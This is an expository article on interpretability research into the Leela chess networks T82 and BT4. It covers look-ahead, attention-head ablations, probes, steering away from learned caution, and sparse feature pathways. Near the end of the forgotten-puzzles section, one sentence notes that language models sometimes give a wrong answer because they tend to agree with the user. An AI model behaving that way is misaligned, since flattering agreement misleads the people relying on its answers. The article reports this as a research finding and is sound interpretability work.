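### Choosing the puzzles

Jenner's team started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a principal variation at least three moves long. Early results on such puzzles were noisy and the effects often small. In a post about the project, Jenner attributes this to the many puzzles that a network can solve by matching patterns. To remove them, the team used a much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 parameters against T82's 109 million. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

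1. The weak network gave each of the player's moves in the principal variation a probability of at most 10%.
2. T82 gave each of those moves at least 50%.
3. The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. The second condition is needed because the researchers look for a particular line inside the network. They know which line to look for when T82 solves a puzzle, but a wrong answer could come from many different mistaken lines. The third condition removes puzzles where the opponent has several good replies, since the player's next move would depend on which reply the opponent chose.

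### Activation patching

A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes between its input and output. T82 keeps a separate list of them for each square and updates it in every layer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes *activation patching* as replacing some activations in one run with those saved from a run on a different input, then observing how the output changes.

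Here the different input is the same puzzle with one small change. A program tried adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving a piece other than a pawn to an empty square, which produced a few hundred altered boards for a typical position. It kept the boards that cut T82's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly lowered the weak network's probability for it. It discarded boards that made the player's position clearly better, since these changes often create a different good move. From the remaining boards, it picked the one that changed the weak network's policy least. The chosen change therefore tends to spoil the winning move in a way that the weak network's policy doesn't reflect.

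In the knight puzzle, the altered board differs on h6, where a piece or pawn now blocks the rook's check from h4, so the sacrifice no longer works.

T82 normally receives the last eight positions, counting the current one, and an altered board has no real history. The team therefore retrained the network slightly to use only the current position, which did not make it weaker. The experiment then has three steps:

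1. Run T82 on the altered board and save its activations.
2. Run it on the original board, but after one chosen layer, replace the activations of one square with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers run normally, and measure how far the winning move's log odds have fallen.

The log odds of a move with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). A fall of 1.88 in the log odds lowers a move's probability from 50% to 13%, or from 90% to 58%.

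In the knight puzzle, h6 is the most important square in an early layer, h4 becomes important in the middle layers, and g6 matters most in a late layer. h6 and g6 matter because of the set-up. The two boards differ only on h6, and the network computes the knight move's score partly from the activations on g6. But nothing in the network's design gives h4 a special role.

The third move's target square also stands out in the averages over all the puzzles. Patching it in layer 10 cuts the winning move's log odds by an average of 1.88. For comparison, the team took the largest effect in each puzzle among the other 61 squares, leaving out the altered square and the first move's target. Those effects average only 0.55, which would take a move from 50% to 37%.

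Patching also lowers the value network's estimate of the chance of winning, with a similar pattern across squares. This is expected, because the policy and value networks share most of their layers.

### One attention weight out of 1.5 million

Patching shows that T82 uses information stored on h4, but not how that information affects a knight move to g6. The attention heads move information between squares, so the team patched the output of each of the network's 360 heads in turn. Head 12 in layer 12, which the papers call L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other.

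Each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for every ordered pair of squares, including each square with itself. In 29.8% of the puzzles, L12H12's largest weight was the one for moving information from the third move's target square to the first move's. In the knight puzzle, this is the weight for moving information from h4 to g6. Jenner's team describes the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one.

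The researchers tested this with *ablation*, which means disabling part of a network to see what it contributes. Setting that single weight to zero cut the winning move's log odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. This is a striking effect for one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, though, ablating the single weight had a smaller effect than this, so L12H12 is at best one route among several.

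A further ablation tested whether the network computes the third move's consequences. Many of T82's heads link squares that are one move apart for a particular piece. The team identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move is a rook move, rook heads might carry information about what the rook would attack from its new square.

The team blocked all information leaving the third move's target square through the attention heads for the piece making that move, except to the square the piece had come from. They kept that link so that the network could still represent the move itself. They used only puzzles whose line continues beyond the third move, so that the move had consequences to work out. In 60% of these, the winning move's log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other types of piece, or blocking information leaving a random square,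 had little effect.

### Reading the third move with a probe

*Probing* means training a small model to read some piece of information from a network's activations. The network itself stays unchanged. Jenner's team modelled their probe on the way L12H12 computes its weights. Given the first move's target t, it assigns every square y a score,

score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(t))

where h(y) is the list of 768 activations on square y, and U and V are matrices that reduce such a list to 32 numbers. Training sets U and V so that the third move's target gets the highest score. A second probe of the same kind then finds the square the piece comes from.

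The team trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Probes applied after layer 12 predicted the third move with 92% accuracy. Probes trained the same way on a copy of T82 with random weights reached 15%.

The copy with random weights shows that the probe does not work out the third move by itself from the arrangement of the pieces, but it is a weak baseline for showing that the trained network looks ahead. A trained network that represents only facts about the current position, such as which squares each side attacks and which pieces are pinned, would still make the third move easier to read than random weights do. A probe can also find information that the network never uses.

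In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told the interviewer, Filan, that the probing result would be only suggestive on its own. The other experiments do show what affects the network's output, but they need interpretation before we can conclude anything about look-ahead. A stronger test would use the probe to make the network play a *different* sensible move, and the team has no such result. Changing the activations by subtracting what the probe reads often harms the network's play, but so do random changes of similar size.

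### Longer lines and other positions

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, using the same network. Cruz reused the original 22,500 puzzles for the shorter lines, but gives the weak network's thresholds as 5% and 70% rather than 10% and 50%. For the seventh move, Cruz collected another 2,200 puzzles.

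The effects are weaker for moves further ahead. Patching the fifth move's target square noticeably lowers the first move's log odds in most types of puzzle, while patching the seventh's has a small effect. Probes also become less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh they do only slightly better than on a random network. Cruz suggests that seven plies is near the limit of how far the network can look ahead.

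How much a later move matters also depends on which squares the moves share. Cruz sorted the puzzles by this and found the same order for the third move and the fifth:

| Player's move, opponent's reply, player's next move | Effect of patching the last target |
|---|---|
| The reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strong |
| All three land on different squares | Moderate |
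| The player's next move lands on the square of the reply | Weak |

The first row includes the knight sacrifice. The head L12H12 matters most in puzzles of this kind, and even more when the line ends in checkmate. Another head in the same layer, L12H17, seems to have a similar function in some longer lines, mainly those without checkmate.

L12H12 responds to much the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs at moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. This suggests that the network reuses a mechanism at different distances ahead, although Cruz reports that some types of puzzle don't fit the pattern.

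### Look-ahead or a pattern that spans several moves?

A commenter on Jenner's post argued that a network could produce all the original results without looking ahead by recognizing patterns that span several moves. In training, the network might first learn that sacrificing a knight on g6 is often good when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. It would then gradually learn that the sacrifice fails in some positions, such as when a black knight on g2 guards h4 or a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6.

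The resulting pattern depends on h4 because the rook has to be able to move there, so patching h4 would ruin the prediction even if the network never worked through the moves. Any successful method has to use information about h4, so finding that information inside the network doesn't show which method the network uses.

On this view, the difference should show in unfamiliar positions. Even if no training game contained a bishop that could block this mate, a general look-ahead procedure could combine what the network has learned about bishops and about checkmate, and reject the sacrifice. A network that relied on the pattern would need examples of the exception to do the same.

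Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between the two. A rule might apply only to these exact squares, or also to their mirror images, to every rook mate on the h-file, to all rook mates, or even to a rook that traps a queen. Jenner placed T82 somewhere in the middle and argued that the attention heads in particular seem to do the same job in a wide variety of positions. Cruz's evidence of reuse at different distances also supports this view, but Cruz says the experiments cannot definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

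This disagreement is partly about what "look-ahead" means. If it means representing future moves and using them to choose the present one, a pattern that includes the rook's arrival on h4 could qualify. The commenter wanted to reserve the term for going through and assessing the resulting positions, which is a much stronger requirement and close to search.

Some evidence about unfamiliar positions comes from another network. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict Stockfish's best move. They removed from its training data every position that could arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens. The network then solved 54.7% of puzzles with such positions, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles.

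The network did far worse on boards with two to four white rooks and up to 15 white knights against a lone king. Its move was among Stockfish's top ten only 13.8% of the time, and almost 10% of its moves were illegal. A conventional search would have no special trouble with these boards, because the rules are the same. So the network generalizes well beyond the exact positions it was trained on, but much less widely than a search does. Nobody has shown that T82 behaves the same way. A puzzle with an extra queen may also still contain a familiar tactic.

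### A test on composed problems

The same commenter later ran a test that uses the network's value, which is its estimated chance of winning. This value should be high if Leela's network picks the first move of a forced mate because it has found the mate, but it might stay low if the network only recognizes a promising kind of move.

For this the critic used composed problems from the website of a German chess problem association. Composed positions look unlike ordinary games, and their solutions tend to be hard to guess. Of the 193,704 problems, 54,424 used the normal rules and had a solution that Stockfish confirmed. In many of these, White wins easily and the difficulty is to win quickly. Leela's training does not reward winning quickly, so the critic kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move. They included 1,274 mates in fewer than ten moves.

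The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems. Its estimated chance of winning averaged only about 40% in the mates it solved, regardless of their length, and about 30% in the mates it failed to solve. When White was far behind in material, the average estimate fell to zero even in solved problems, although all the problems are forced wins. The network also solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, the opposite of what the critic would expect from a player that looks ahead.

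The critic concluded that deliberate calculation cannot account for a substantial part of the network's skill at puzzles, but accepted that the results also fit a mixture of calculation and pattern recognition in which pattern recognition contributes most.

Jenner answered that these problems are probably too hard. Leela's network may often choose the right first move because it looks natural, without finding why it wins. The original experiments used the weak network to remove such cases. Jenner predicted that the patching effects would be smaller on the composed problems, that the weak network would often give the right first move a substantial probability, and that Leela's network would often go wrong later in the line. Jenner offered to check these predictions if the critic shared the problems.

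The low estimates are good evidence that the network often finds the first move of a composed problem without finding the win. They are weaker evidence about the original puzzles, where T82 gives at least 50% to each of the player's moves and patching the third move's target also lowers the value.

The trend with mate length is harder to interpret. The critic suggested that short mates have more surprising first moves because the composer has fewer later moves to make clever. In puzzles that aren't composed, the newer Leela network BT4 does worse as mates get longer.

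The two ended up with fairly similar views. Jenner thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of the network's strength, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

### How the choice of puzzles affects the evidence

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that patching can put a network into internal states that never occur naturally, and that an explanation may cover only a narrow dataset. Jenner's comparisons with other squares and heads partly address the first risk, because patching those would also have had large effects if any disturbance of this size upset the network. The second risk is more serious here.

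The team kept only puzzles that T82 solves and a weak network does not, and chose alterations that the weak network hardly responds to. These choices are sensible for finding a mechanism, but they can't show how often the network uses it. Jenner reports that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, though only from informal observation. Jenner told Filan that even some of the selected puzzles show almost no effect. Jenner guesses that the network always does some look-ahead, but that it often makes no difference because simpler rules already give the right move.

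Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests on puzzles where T82 chooses the wrong move and found similar signs of look-ahead along the correct line, which makes the restriction to solved puzzles less of a concern.

A bigger problem is that the filtering favored puzzles in which the first two moves have the same target, usually because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. These make up 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before the filtering. When the team separated the two kinds of puzzle, the effects were generally much weaker where the targets differed. For L12H12, the result reversed in those puzzles, and removing the single weight between the third and first targets had less effect than removing the other 4,095. The clearest part of the mechanism may therefore be specific to sacrifices, or at least to captures on the square where a piece has just landed.

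Patching the target square of the opponent's reply has little effect when that square differs from the target squares of the other moves. Cruz found the same for the opponent's second reply. But Cruz could use probes to decode the opponent's moves from the activations with high accuracy, so the network seems to represent them.

One possible reason is that the replies in these puzzles are obvious. Another is that the measurement tests for a fall in the move's log odds, which may be the wrong direction. If the network lost the information that Black can capture the knight, it would rate the move to g6 no worse, and perhaps better, so the log odds would not fall.

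This leaves a gap, because taking the opponent's best reply into account is central to minimax. A better test would use a tempting move that a single reply refutes. In the earlier example, White can take a knight but is then checkmated by rook to e1. If the network rejects the capture by looking ahead, patching e1 should make the capture *more* likely.

### What separates look-ahead from search

The original experiments follow one line per puzzle. They show that T82 represents moves along that line and that these representations affect its choice of move, but not that it compares that line with others. Jenner points out that a network could follow one promising line and, if that line fails, fall back on some safe-looking move without examining where it leads, which would be look-ahead without search.

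The experiments also don't show in which direction the computation runs. Jenner explained to Filan that the network might start from an attractive checkmate and work out how to prepare it, or it might start from several possible first moves and evaluate each by its best follow-up.

Cruz looked for signs that T82 also looks ahead along a second line. Among more than four million puzzles, Cruz found about 600 in which T82 gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and had a clear continuation for both. Patching the target square of one line's third move often raised the log odds of the other line's first move.

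A comparison would produce this result, but it could also arise simply because the policy's probabilities have to add up to 1. Suppose two moves have 45% each and the others share 10%. If patching halves the weight of one move before the program rescales the probabilities, the other rises to about 58%, even if the network evaluated each move separately. So the result is stronger evidence that T82 looks ahead along two lines than that it compares them.

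An informal test by Jenner's team avoids this problem by using the network's estimated chance of winning, which is not divided among the moves. In a few positions with two different ways to start a mating attack, interfering with either one alone left the estimate high. Interfering with both lowered it by more than the sum of the separate effects. A maximum over two options behaves this way, and taking a maximum is a basic step of minimax. The team did not test this systematically because suitable positions were hard to find automatically.

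### The three questions

T82 may compare possible futures at run time. In many sharp tactical positions, it represents at least one future line and uses it to choose a move. There are signs that it sometimes represents two lines, and Jenner strongly suspects that it compares them, but these experiments don't establish that it does so regularly.

None of these studies found a separate objective either. T82 has a value output, but the policy doesn't read it, so reversing its sign would leave the policy's moves unchanged. Jenner thinks it quite unlikely that the network contains a general-purpose search with a replaceable goal, and suspects that any search it does is specific to chess and relies heavily on rules of thumb. Even if the network has a goal, the results don't show whether that goal is winning or something else that usually goes with winning. Unless T82 represents an objective and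 uses it to search, it does not meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer, even if it looks ahead.

Like other networks that run once per move, T82 can't use extra run-time computation to continue a line beyond the point where its representation of future moves fades out.

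## Winning moves that Leela's network finds and then rejects

The look-ahead experiments show that future moves affect T82's choice, but they don't show that those moves decide it. Sandmann and colleagues looked for puzzles in which T82 favours the winning move partway through its computation and then outputs a different one. They found thousands, and in most of the puzzles they could test, T82 still showed signs of looking ahead along the winning line.

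### Reading a move from every layer

T82's layers are numbered 0 to 14, and it normally computes its policy from only the last layer's activations. Researchers use the *logit lens* to read a move choice from an earlier layer. For layer 9, for example, they pass its activations to the part of the network that computes the policy, as if layers 10 to 14 had added nothing.

In many transformers this is simple, because each layer adds its output to a running total. T82 also rescales the total after each addition, so activations from an early layer are not in the form the policy takes as input. Sandmann's team therefore set the later layers' outputs to zero but kept their rescaling. They chose not to train a small decoder for each layer to predict the final output, because such a decoder would tend to hide the disagreements they wanted to find.

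In one puzzle that T82 solves, Black sacrifices a knight on g3 with check and then mates with a rook on h6. At layer 0 the policy favours captures. At layer 9 it gives 49% to a queen check that loses the queen, and at layer 12 it gives 52% to playing the rook to h6 at once. The knight sacrifice becomes the top move at layer 13 and has 88% at the final layer.

The team also had the policies from all the layers play each other, starting from 200 openings.

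| Policy read from | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

The last three layers add 1,151 points, or 60% of the total gain, while layers 6 to 10 add only 89. The middle layers may still do a lot, because a layer's policy may leave out much of what the network has computed by then. The policy scores a move from the contents of its starting and destination squares, so information elsewhere on the board can't raise the score until a layer moves it to one of those squares. L12H12, the attention head that moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's, is in layer 12, where the ratings begin to climb, though that may be a coincidence.

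### Forgotten puzzles

A *forgotten puzzle* is one in which the correct first move is the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the final output. The team filtered Lichess puzzles much as the original look-ahead study had, but also required T82 to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played. This means T82 can finish the winning lines that it fails to start. The filtered set contains 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 similarly difficult ones that T82 solves.

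In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning the player's material falls below its starting level at some point in the line. T82 plays a quiet move instead of the solution in 68.3%. The filter probably accounts for some of the sacrifices, since it also favours lines in which the opponent captures the piece that has just moved.

In one of these puzzles, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check. White recaptures, and Black then moves a rook to d1 for checkmate. T82 instead retreats the queen to c8.

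| Probability of | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 | 45.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

T82's value output gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning in the position after the capture and a 0.3% chance in the position after the retreat. Over the whole filtered set, it favours the position after the correct move in 97.0% of puzzles.

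Those values come from running the network again after the move, so the policy and the value don't contradict each other about the same position. At the puzzle position, T82's estimated chance of winning averages 21.6% in forgotten puzzles, against 63.0% in solved ones. It rises to 75.6% after the correct move is played.

### Does the look-ahead fail?

One possible explanation is that T82 fails to look ahead in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by repeating the original patching, ablation and probing tests. T82 still gives the correct move some probability, so they could measure whether that probability depends on the later moves.

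Leela's network usually still looks ahead to the third move in forgotten puzzles. Patching could test this in 5,597 of them. In 85.9% of these, patching the third move's target square lowered the correct move's log odds by a larger amount than 95% of patches to random squares did. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In the queen sacrifice, setting attention head L12H12's weight between d1 and f1 to zero cut the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Of four other heads that Cruz had linked to look-ahead, two showed a similar pattern in forgotten puzzles and two showed no visible effect.

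These results don't show that look-ahead led an earlier layer to favour the right move. In the example, the capture on f1 already ranks first at layer 0, and the next three moves in the ranking are also queen captures. A general preference for captures explains this better than look-ahead does. The jump from 60% to 88% at layer 12 is more suggestive of look-ahead.

The team also tested 2,068 puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move still led at layer 13. Cutting the single L12H12 weight made the correct move lose its lead in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% for cutting the head's other 4,095 weights. Also cutting the matching weight in a second head, L13H3, raised the figure to 44.4%, against 7.5% for a similar control. The team calls these rates lower bounds because the information may also travel by other routes. In the remaining puzzles, the lead may depend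 on those routes or on some simpler pattern.

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that T82 "computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it". The low values T82 gives the puzzle positions are a reason to doubt that it computes the solution. Its value output was trained on games in which a search chose the moves, and a search nearly always finds these wins, so if T82 had established that the line wins, one would expect it to rate the puzzle position highly. The test on composed problems raised the same doubt.

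The doubt isn't decisive, because the policy and the value are both computed from the last layer, and whatever lowers the correct move there may lower the value too. The team's explanation is that the value reflects the moves T82's policy would play. Averaging the estimated chances of winning after every legal move, weighted by the policy's probabilities, gives 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that T82 outputs directly. The tests support the claim that T82 represents the winning line and gives it some weight, but it is less clear whether T82 ever represents the line as winning.

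### Steering the network away from caution

The team suspected that a learned preference for safe play pushes the winning moves down. To measure such preferences, they used Stockfish 8, a 2016 version whose hand-written evaluation has separate terms for things like king safety and threats. For each term c, they calculated how much a layer's policy would change it on average,

Δc = Σ π(m) · (c(s′) − c(s))

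where π(m) is the probability of move m, s is the current position and s′ is the position after the move. In 10,000 positions from games between engines, the early and middle layers leaned towards making threats and exposing the opponent's king. The late layers leaned increasingly towards protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

To find out whether this shift causes the forgetting, the team changed it. For each term, they worked out which direction of change in a layer's activations would most increase the final policy's Δc, averaged over ordinary positions. They then added a multiple of that direction to the activations of every square,

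h′ = h + α · r · v

where h is the square's list of activations, v is the direction scaled to length 1, r is the average length of such lists at that layer, and α sets the strength. A negative α reduces the preference.

The best setting, applied after layer 13, reduced the weight T82 gives to limiting the opponent's threats. On 10,000 general puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The team chose the strength on one half of the puzzles and measured the result on the other, over 200 random splits. In the full set, T82 solved 519 puzzles it had failed before but failed 129 it had solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the filtered forgotten puzzles, which the team had not used to choose it. Random directions helped much less.

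Almost all the solutions to forgotten puzzles begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so steering the network towards such moves might be enough to produce this result. The team found that terms closely tied to particular types of move tended to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45. But three of the four safety terms, including the one about the opponent's threats, worked better than expected from that correlation. So the type of move doesn't seem to explain the whole effect.

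Besides recovering solutions from earlier layers, the steering solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, which accounts for about 240 of the 519 gains. Some of those solutions may have ranked near the top at an earlier layer, but steering also seems to make T82 play more boldly in general, which helps it solve puzzles.

### Is the training objective to blame?

If the searches that T82's policy learned to imitate also neglected these sacrifices, T82 would only be doing what its training asked for.

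Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the original self-play search on every forgotten puzzle. The search typically stopped after about 860 visits and gave the correct move 93.1% of them on average. The correct move received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. In 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but only 7.3% of solved ones, the output of layer 13 was closer to the search's distribution of visits than the final output was, as measured by the policy's training loss.

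They therefore attribute the mistakes to the network rather than its objective. This is fair in that training on these positions would have penalized T82's answers. But they also say that the positions most likely never came up in training, and training only improves the average over positions that do. If sound sacrifices are rare in self-play, a network of limited size may do better on average by generally avoiding sacrifices. The mix of training positions would then favour the habit behind these mistakes, even though the objective would be right for each puzzle.

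### What search repairs, and what it costs

The full Leela engine rarely makes these mistakes, because it searches. The team ran it with different limits on the number of positions it could search, using either T82's normal policy or the policy read from layer 13. Both versions used T82's normal value output. The table shows how often the engine played the correct first move.

| Puzzles and policy | 1 position | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 |
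|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten, final policy | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% |
| Forgotten, layer 13 policy | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% |
| Solved, final policy | 100.0% | 99.98% | >99.99% | >99.99% | 100.0% |
| Solved, layer 13 policy | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.97% |

Search can correct the policy's mistake because T82 usually evaluates the position well once the correct move has been played. In the queen sacrifice, the first visit to the capture returns a near-certain win while every other move looks lost, so the search puts most of its later visits there. The policy's low probability only delays that first visit. Because of this delay, a search using the final policy needs 32 positions to do slightly better than one using the layer 13 policy does with 8.

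Search can't help much if the value estimate is also wrong. The self-play search missed the solution in 49 forgotten puzzles, mostly because T82 rated the position after the correct move as lost.

### Caution may pay in ordinary games

In whole games without search, T82's layer 13 policy is 598 Elo weaker than the full network, so the forgotten puzzles alone are clearly a poor guide to what the last layer contributes. That layer presumably does much more than add caution, so caution can't account for the whole difference.

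Even in the filtered puzzles, the last layer corrects the first move more often than it spoils it. Based on the shares in the table, it moves the correct answer into first place in about 5,500 solved puzzles and out of first place in about 3,800 forgotten ones.

Outside puzzles, most moves that give up a queen simply lose it, and a policy that runs once can't check whether a particular sacrifice works. Some bias against sacrifices is therefore sensible, particularly in a network built to work with a search that can correct it. The team tested the steered network only on puzzles, so the effect of steering on playing strength in games is unknown. It may be harmful, since training BT4 on puzzle solutions alone made it weaker in games.

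Training never rewarded the policy at layer 9 or layer 12 for being right, so T82 may simply add up considerations for and against each move, with those against sacrifices coming in late. The team's word for what happens in the last layers, "override", suggests instead that T82 settles on a move and then rejects it. The steering results fit either description.

The team also applied the logit lens to four other Leela networks of various sizes and found forgotten puzzles in all of them. However, they ran the look-ahead and steering tests only on T82, so the evidence that caution causes the forgetting comes from one network. Stockfish's terms are also only a stand-in for whatever T82 represents about safety, and the team hasn't worked out how the network implements the preference.

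### If look-ahead does not decide the move

The forgotten puzzles make it harder to name an objective that T82 could be optimizing in the mechanistic sense. Its value output, the most obvious candidate, doesn't work because if T82 were run on the position after each legal move, that output would rate the correct move above T82's actual choice in nearly all of these puzzles. Predicting the search's visits doesn't work either, because the search would have given most of its visits to the move that T82 rejects.

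T82's caution looks more like a bias for or against certain kinds of move than a preference among the outcomes they lead to, because in the queen sacrifice it outweighs a mate in two. An optimizer's objective can include caution, so one could still argue that T82 searches for moves that are both strong and safe. Stockfish's old evaluation, for example, had a king-safety term. But Stockfish applied that term to the positions at the end of its lines, and a forced mate overrode it.

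Look-ahead therefore seems to be one of several influences on T82's move. Even after finding the mechanism, a researcher can't predict that T82 will play every mate whose moves it represents. Sandmann and colleagues point to related findings in language models, where researchers can read a correct answer from the middle layers but the model then gives a wrong one, either after misleading examples in the prompt or because it tends to agree with the user.

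A network that plays the wrong move may still be able to find the right one. T82 gets all the forgotten puzzles wrong on its own, but it gets more than half of them right with either a small change to its activations or a search of eight positions.

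## How Leela's network weighs rival moves

The logit lens shows which move leads at each layer, but not what counts for or against it. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to find that out for BT4, the newer Leela transformer. They split its computation into parts that a person can interpret, then traced which parts support each of several moves in the same position.

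### Starting from human concepts

In earlier work, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for concepts that chess players already use by training linear probes on AlphaZero's convolutional network (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*). The concepts included terms from Stockfish 8's evaluation and 116 that the researchers defined themselves, such as whether a player has both bishops. They fitted a separate probe for each concept at every layer and at many stages of training.

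Many concepts became readable in AlphaZero's network after about 32,000 of its million training steps. When the team predicted AlphaZero's value output from piece counts alone, the weight for each piece was close to its value in chess textbooks, although AlphaZero had never trained on human games.

The probes also hinted at look-ahead. Those for whether the opponent threatens mate in one kept improving through the later layers. In 12 positions, the probe for Stockfish's total score predicted a score far too favourable to White, and in all of them White could recapture Black's queen. Stockfish leaves such exchanges to its search, but McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network has to anticipate some of them itself.

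Probing can detect only concepts that someone has listed in advance, and detecting a concept doesn't prove that the network uses it. For most concepts, probe accuracy stopped rising about halfway through the network, so the later layers remained largely unexplained.

### Splitting the network into features

Researchers who want to work without a list of concepts can't just read off what each neuron does. A network represents more things than it has neurons, so a typical neuron takes part in several unrelated computations. Attention heads have the same problem. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* that about a quarter of the functions they isolated in language models involve several heads.

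The remedy is a *sparse replacement layer*, which learns to imitate part of a network while using only a few units, called *features*, at a time. Each layer of BT4 has an attention part, which moves information between squares, and a second part, which processes each square separately. Lin's team trained replacements for both parts in all 15 layers, using positions from Lichess games. For the second part, the replacement's output on a square is

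ŷ = b + Σ z(i) · w(i), over the 30 strongest features

where z(i) is how strongly feature i responds, w(i) is that feature's fixed list of numbers and b is a constant list. There are 16,384 features to choose from, so each can specialize. The attention replacement works in much the same way, except that its features draw their strength from other squares, and a researcher can see which ones.

Some features are easy to interpret. One responds only to enemy knights, and another marks squares that an enemy rook guards along its rank. Three chess players rated how consistently features responded, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 4.15 for features of the second part, 3.73 for attention features, and 2.05 for ordinary neurons.

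Tactical features are less clear-cut. Under the team's rule for one of them, it marks squares where the enemy queen threatens checkmate. Only 67% of the squares where it was active fitted the rule, and it was active on only 10% of the squares that did. Lin and colleagues think the network often divides a concept more finely than their rules do. Other features have no clear interpretation, and language models can't yet label them reliably. The replacements also reproduce the original layers imperfectly. Some capture little more than 60% of the variation in the output, and the analysis can't include what they miss.

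### Building a pathway

A *pathway* is a map of the features that matter for one move. The team builds it in four steps:

1. Run BT4 on the position and record which features are active on which squares.
2. Switch off one feature at a time, by subtracting z(i) · w(i) from that square's activations, and measure how the move's probability changes.
3. Keep the features with the largest influence, 200 of them in the main example.
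4. Switch off each of these again and record how the later ones respond. Draw a link wherever a later feature changes by more than 10%.

Up to 30 features can be active on each square in each of the 30 replacement layers, or 57,600 in one position. The pathway keeps well under 1% of them.

### A missed mate in one

In the main example, White's queen on h3 can checkmate by taking the pawn on h7. White's bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and Black's rook on f7 can't recapture because Black's own knight on g7 is in the way. But BT4 ranks taking the knight with a pawn higher.

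| Move | Original position | Without White's g2 pawn | Without the g2 pawn feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Parts of the mating move's pathway make sense in chess terms. Three attention features in different layers carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Blocking the link between those squares in all three lowered the mate's probability from 28.8% to 23.4%. Subtracting twice each feature's normal contribution lowered it to 0.7%, but that pushes the network well outside its usual range.

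The test of Black's defence is more informative. The feature for squares guarded by an enemy rook is active on g7 but not on h7. When the team copied its activation to h7, as if the rook guarded that square too, the mate's probability fell to 9.3%. BT4 therefore clearly uses information about whether Black can recapture, whereas the patching experiments on T82 had found little sign that the opponent's replies affect the choice of move. However, BT4 may represent only which squares the rook guards, not the recapture as a future move.

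### Why the g2 pawn matters

The g2 pawn plays no part in the mate, yet deleting it makes BT4 give the right move a probability close to 1. Lin's team concludes that BT4 gives too much weight to a defensive concern, and calls this "defensive fixation". The pawn protects White's queen on h3, and with the queen safe, the network favours what they describe as a more conservative continuation.

They tested the explanation in three ways. Switching off the feature that detects the pawn had nearly the same effect as deleting the pawn, as the table shows. It also weakened by 37% a later feature on h3, which responds to queen exchanges and tends to be stronger when the queen is protected. Directly subtracting twice that later feature's contribution raised the mate's probability by only 3.6 percentage points. Switching off the pawn feature also moved a signal for rook or queen threats from g2 to g7.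 Copying that signal to g7 in the original position lowered the pawn capture's probability by only 3.2 points.

The last two effects go in the predicted direction but are tiny beside a rise of more than 60 points, so most of the mechanism is still missing. The comparison with the pawnless board is also less clean than it looks. Black's queen is apparently on d7, facing White's along the diagonal, so without the g2 pawn Black could take White's queen for nothing. Moving the queen really is more urgent on that board, and BT4 may simply be responding to this. (Taking a knight with check isn't an obviously cautious move either.)

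The network's raw scores, before the program turns them into probabilities, support this reading. Deleting the pawn raised the mate's score by 1.55 and lowered its two rivals' scores by 4.55 and 3.37. Even if the mate's score had not changed, its probability would have risen to about 70%. BT4 therefore ranked the mate first largely because the other moves' scores fell.

Whatever the cause, the original choice is a mistake, because the safety of White's queen doesn't matter once Black is mated. Sandmann and colleagues found a similar tendency towards safe play in T82's late layers. But the BT4 example is only one position, and an unusual one, since BT4 solves almost every mate-in-one puzzle.

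### How separate the pathways are

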